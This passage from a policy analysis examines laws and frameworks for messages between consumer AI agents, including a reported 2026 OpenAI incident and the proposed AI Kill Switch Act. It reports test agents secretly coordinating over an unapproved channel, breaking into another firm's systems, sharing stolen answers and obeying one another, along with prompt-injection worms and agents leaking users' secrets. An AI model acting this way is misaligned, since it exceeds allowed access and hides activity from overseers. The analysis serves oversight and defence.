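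Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required AI agents to make clear to people that they are AI, unless that is obvious. This applies if Marta's agent emails Joel and he reads the message himself, but the Act is unclear on whether it applies if only Joel's agent reads it. A cautious provider would include the disclosure anyway, since it can't know which of them will read the email.

The record-keeping duty covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it does not apply to an agent that arranges dinners. If Marta's agent sent a job application to an employer's screening agent, the duty would apply to the screening agent. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Someone who uses an agent privately has no duties under the Act as its user.

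The Act's rules on the most capable models leave more room for interpretation. Its introductory text mentions models that copy themselves as a possible systemic risk. A self-spreading prompt copies only text, not the model, so the European Commission would have to argue that such a prompt spreading among millions of agents is a comparable danger. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could require a provider to change how its agents handle incoming messages.

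The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract with each other even if no person knew of the terms. If a buyer's agent agrees to buy a bike from a seller's agent, neither person can escape the deal merely because no human approved it.

The robocall rule comes closest to restricting a single channel. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under a 1991 law. The rule applies whether a person or another agent answers the phone. California's AI laws are less relevant. One prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, and another requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

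The Federal Trade Commission could act most easily against a false promise. For example, it could examine whether Meta misleads customers by describing Muse's computer as closed to other people's agents when their Muse reads email from strangers' agents. A case based on unfairness would be harder, because the Commission would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. Meta could answer that users choose whether to let Muse read their mail.

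Data-protection law regulates the content of an exchange more closely. In the EU and UK, it requires companies to design their products so that, by default, they don't expose personal data to an unlimited number of people without the user's involvement. A regulator could apply this rule to an agent that posts its user's details on a public forum unprompted. A private person's household activities are exempt, so the duties fall mainly on the provider. But a person can lose the exemption by publishing other people's details on an open website.

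The case for relying on existing law is strongest when a victim can identify who caused a substantial loss. It is much weaker for a worm that costs each of 100,000 people $50, because few victims would sue over that amount and most could not trace the message that infected their agents.

### The incident behind the debate

Much of the 2026 debate followed an incident that July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents meant to be isolated in internal tests had exchanged messages and jointly broken into another company's systems. Two staff members from METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They also described agents coordinating through an unapproved channel.

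The incident did not involve a consumer product. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and was testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect customers' data or how its products worked. In preliminary experiments afterwards, adding the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products made the models over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often consumer agents such as Dot or Muse would behave this way.

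Some of the lessons do apply to consumer products. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents communicated anyway. Removing an official messaging feature would not isolate consumer agents either, because they also share inboxes and web pages.

The agents also followed each other's instructions too readily. One paused because it doubted that a step was authorised, then continued after another agent told it to. An agent that negotiates or makes appointments could make the same mistake without any hacking.

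The messages continued after an OpenAI team saw some of the activity in late May, more than a month before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that the channel existed or why it mattered. A consumer provider that keeps good logs could fail in the same way if nobody is required to act on them.

The hundredfold reduction also depends on the provider's safeguards. Someone who connects the same model to a self-hosted agent would not automatically get them.

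OpenAI says that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own", and it trains and sells systems in which several agents share a task through an approved tool. It is concerned about agents on separate tasks that find their own way to collaborate. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position, but the distinction is reasonable. Marta and Joel want their agents to arrange a dinner, and would object only if the agents started working on something else.

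OpenAI also promised to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when another agent tries to persuade them otherwise. This training is harder for agents that serve different consumers than for one company's team of agents. Joel wants his agent to consider proposals from Marta's agent, although Marta has no authority over his. The model would have to learn that other agents may make requests but can never expand its permissions. If the training worked, it would also slow self-spreading prompts.

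### Whether closing channels creates hidden ones

One argument against restrictions is that agents denied an approved channel may improvise one that nobody logs. OpenAI's findings give this some support. The company believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents had an official collaboration tool. Some agents learned that working together was useful and found ways to do it when the tool was missing. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

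But the lack of an approved channel may have mattered less than the difficulty of the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the hidden channel. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before. Agents that had more room to reason also joined the discussions more often. An approved channel would not have made the tasks any easier, and OpenAI would probably not have approved the exchange of stolen answers. Rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible, which OpenAI says it now does more widely, addresses the cause more directly than providing a channel would.

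Closing channels can also make the remaining ones easier to watch. If Joel's agent may contact people only by email, a message it leaves on a web page is clearly out of place. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system, which checks the reasoning a model writes as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. For such monitoring to work on consumer agents, the provider must run it on them too, and the written reasoning must still accurately reflect what the model is doing.

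A proper test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without an approved channel, and count the hidden messages each time. Until someone publishes one, the argument supports designing restrictions carefully but is too weak to justify having none. In consumer products, the more common cause may be providers switching to email to avoid strict rules on A2A.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut off their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

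The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would update both definitions annually. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

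OpenAI would almost certainly qualify, while the non-profit foundation behind OpenClaw would not. But many copies of OpenClaw run on models from large companies, which could cut them off. The owner of a self-hosted agent could then switch to a model that runs on their own computer.

The table lists the measures in the bill. The last column gives their likely effect on communication, which the bill itself never mentions.

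| Measure | Status in the bill | Likely effect on messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from running, or shut the system down | Companies must be able to do it | Stops every agent that uses the system, including harmless ones |
| End users' access | Companies must be able to do it | Stops those users' agents altogether |
| Suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" | Companies must be able to do it | Could stop infected agents, or perhaps one kind of exchange |
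| Slow the system down | The department must consider requiring it | Acts as a rate limit on everything the agents do |
| Disable or restrict one capability | The department must consider requiring it | Could turn off messaging and leave other functions working |
| Return to an earlier version or a backup | The department must consider requiring it | Helps if only the newest version is vulnerable |

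The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system as a requirement. The bill itself only requires the department to consider throttling when it writes its rules. Companies could oppose a throttling requirement at that stage, although slowing a system is much less disruptive than stopping it.

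The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that received one would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

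Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, less than either maximum penalty. A company with $50 billion a year would earn about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order for some time, although the government could also go to court to enforce the order.

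### Whether the bill could reach one channel

Of the required measures, the power to suspend a "use pattern" comes closest to restricting one channel. The department might treat reading Moltbook posts as such a pattern and tell Meta to suspend it for every Muse user. But the bill refers to suspending access to the AI system, so Meta could object that the power covers cutting off particular customers, not removing one activity from the product.

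Restricting a capability fits better. An emergency order must be proportionate and "may include" any of the required measures, which suggests the department could choose others. The department could therefore probably use the bill to restrict one channel, but only for one company's agents. If it made Meta stop Muse from sending email, self-hosted agents could still email each other.

The definition of a covered incident is a bigger problem. One type is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A worm that cost each victim $50 to clean up would have to reach two million people to qualify. But the definition also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could describe any agent that obeys an injected instruction, even one that only forwards one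 of Joel's emails.

On that reading, companies would have to report every successful prompt injection they discovered, which the sponsors probably do not want. The bill would require the department to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems, but not of incidents. Congress would do better to clarify that definition itself.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is also too long to help stop a worm. In the later version of the Morris II study, each compromised email assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. Even at the slower rate, a worm would go through five generations in 15 days, and the fifth would contain 3.2 million assistants if there were that many to infect. Under its new policy for the most severe alerts in its own research, OpenAI pauses the activity if staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.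 A consumer provider would need to respond at a similar speed, well before the government could issue an order.

The bill's sponsors announced it as a response to OpenAI's case, but it might not have applied to that case, because its definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the test's controlled environment. The bill would be clearer if it specified whether it covers an incident that starts in a test and harms outsiders.

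Supporters of the kill switch bill point out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful AI systems. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that even with the bill, the government would still rely on companies to cooperate. Bill Gates thinks policymakers should require monitoring instead, because AI systems can't yet take over computers and resist being shut down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

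A provider of consumer agents needs both. Suppose a worm infects 500 of a provider's million agents. Without monitoring, the provider can't tell which 500 to suspend. If it can only shut down every agent, it has to interrupt 999,500 healthy ones, some of which may be handling a medical appointment or a payment. The graduated measures are therefore more useful here than the kill switch the bill is named after.

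The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July 2026 and was still in the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If Congress does not, supporters will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

### Other proposals in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, deals more directly with agents meeting strangers. According to Giella, it would have the US standards institute NIST develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant or revoke the agents' access. These standards could help complete the common identity system that A2A and Web Bot Auth only partly provide. But the bill alone would not make every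 provider follow them, and Gottheimer presented it mainly as a way for organisations to protect their networks.

In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, another bill to require a shutdown mechanism. Both parties have supported such proposals, but Congress has made little progress towards passing any.

It is also unclear whether states could act first. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law on agent identity might still be allowed, since identity is not on that list, but a law requiring providers to report worms might not. A revised outline that one of the bill's sponsors published on 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal standard does. Lieu also opposes using federal rules to cap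 what states may require.

One federal rule is easier for providers to follow than 50 state rules. An agent that emails people across the country may not know which state a recipient lives in, so if the rules depended on the recipient's location, the provider would have to guess or apply the strictest version everywhere. The case for letting states set stricter rules is that Congress may take years to respond to a problem that already exists.

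### The UK Information Commissioner

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has applied existing data-protection law to agents. In a January 2026 report, it said that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of agents they develop or use. On 8 October it confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO's concerns included agents that bypassed protections and used unauthorised communication channels.

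Enquiries are not findings that anyone broke the law, but the ICO has already rejected one likely defence. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On this view, a provider could not avoid responsibility for a leak by saying that its agent had decided to send the message.

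The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that the call creates no binding duties. The ICO will use the answers to help prepare its guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it will take into account when it enforces the law.

The 37-page document covers six subjects, including security, transparency and who is responsible when several companies are involved. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence. Several would matter when two consumers' agents communicate:

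| What the ICO wants to know | Why it matters between two consumers' agents |
|---|---|
| How companies keep one user's session separate from another's | A stranger could otherwise extract a secret from an agent that serves several people |
| How logs record an agent's identity and resist tampering | Joel and Marta could compare reliable records after a dispute |
| How agents summarise what they did and whose data they used | Joel could learn that his agent had revealed when he would be away |
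| How developers explain each company's legal role | Each user would know which provider to complain to |

Session isolation would be the most immediately useful of these. Pirch and colleagues tested four self-hosted agents, and all four gave one user's secret to another user. A company whose service did this in Britain would find it hard to justify under existing data-protection law, even without a new code.

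The request about logs is more difficult because the same law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. The ICO could reduce this conflict by specifying which events a log should record and how soon the company should delete the message text.

The ICO also asked whether uncertainty about data protection had delayed or prevented deployments. The question is fair, because a small provider that can't tell whether its agent is allowed to answer a stranger's message might leave out the feature, while a large competitor can pay lawyers to interpret the law. However, companies may exaggerate these effects to obtain lighter rules.

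### The Gradient Institute's levels of shared governance

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared the framework by Reid and colleagues. The framework names each level of shared governance and gives a basis for trust at each one.

| Level | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Consumer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | One user's Dot gives work to Codex |
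| Federated governance | Several parties accept a shared framework | The framework or its operator vouches for participants | Agents trade on a marketplace |
| Open environment | No central authority | Agents verify each other, or have no trust at all | Marta's agent emails Joel's |

The framework leaves out exchanges between two consumers' agents, so the consumer examples extend it. Reid and colleagues do observe that consumers can approve their own use of an agent without the checks that a company's risk or compliance staff would make. This gap matters because the controls they describe need someone with the time and authority to apply them, and a consumer like Joel is unlikely to assess the risks of his agent's contacts before arranging dinner.

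The framework describes two options for an open environment. The first is to limit what the agent can do. Joel's agent might accept proposed dates and return only "yes" or "no", without reading free text or opening his files. This would block most prompt injections, and Joel's provider could do it without anyone else's agreement. But the agent could not negotiate over the restaurant, and such negotiation is much of the reason to use an agent.

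The other is to keep general-purpose agents and build common systems for establishing trust between them. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, in which many independent parties adopt shared standards instead of obeying one authority. Identity registers, records of an agent's past conduct and shared logs could support it. Joel's agent could then give more freedom to an agent with a good record than to an unknown one. Someone would have to pay for these systems, correct false complaints and stop people from abandoning a bad record by opening a new account.

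A provider could begin with a narrow agent and allow more kinds of exchange as identity systems improve. It could keep payments tightly restricted while letting agents discuss restaurants freely, because a mistake about a restaurant does little harm. The framework makes no policy recommendations, including on whether a government should fund common systems or make providers join them.

OpenAI's incident shows that central control does not guarantee safety. OpenAI alone governed the agents and could inspect, change or stop every one of them, but it did not understand the warning signs in time. The people running a shared framework for consumer agents would face the same problem with less information and less power over each participant.

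Reid and colleagues also explain why rules for human organisations do not apply neatly to AI agents. A company can dismiss a careless employee, but an agent may exist only for one task, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it. The framework therefore calls for an identifiable party to be responsible for each agent. For consumer agents, the user could be responsible for the errand they requested and the provider for the safeguards. The law would decide what happens when both contributed to the harm.

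### Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital industry, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Later that year, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes intelligence partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Both documents give organisations non-binding advice.

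Singapore's guidance is the broader of the two. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. For Joel's agent, this would mean the provider explaining what the agent can do and which decisions remain his. The security agencies focus more on containing failures. They advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, start with low-risk tasks, and avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data or systems. For Joel, this would favour giving the agent a separate calendar rather than access to his whole mailbox.

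The difference in emphasis matters most when a user doesn't understand the risk, because limiting an agent's access protects even people who don't read a clear explanation. But if a provider follows the security agencies' advice too strictly, its agent may be able to do few useful errands, and some customers will then turn to a self-hosted agent with fewer protections.

Reid and colleagues list both documents as guidance on governing single agents, a foundation for managing groups of them. An organisation that followed either could reduce the damage its agent does after reading a bad message. It would still need to agree with the other side on identity, permissions and who should stop the exchange. Two consumers who connect their agents usually have no such agreement.
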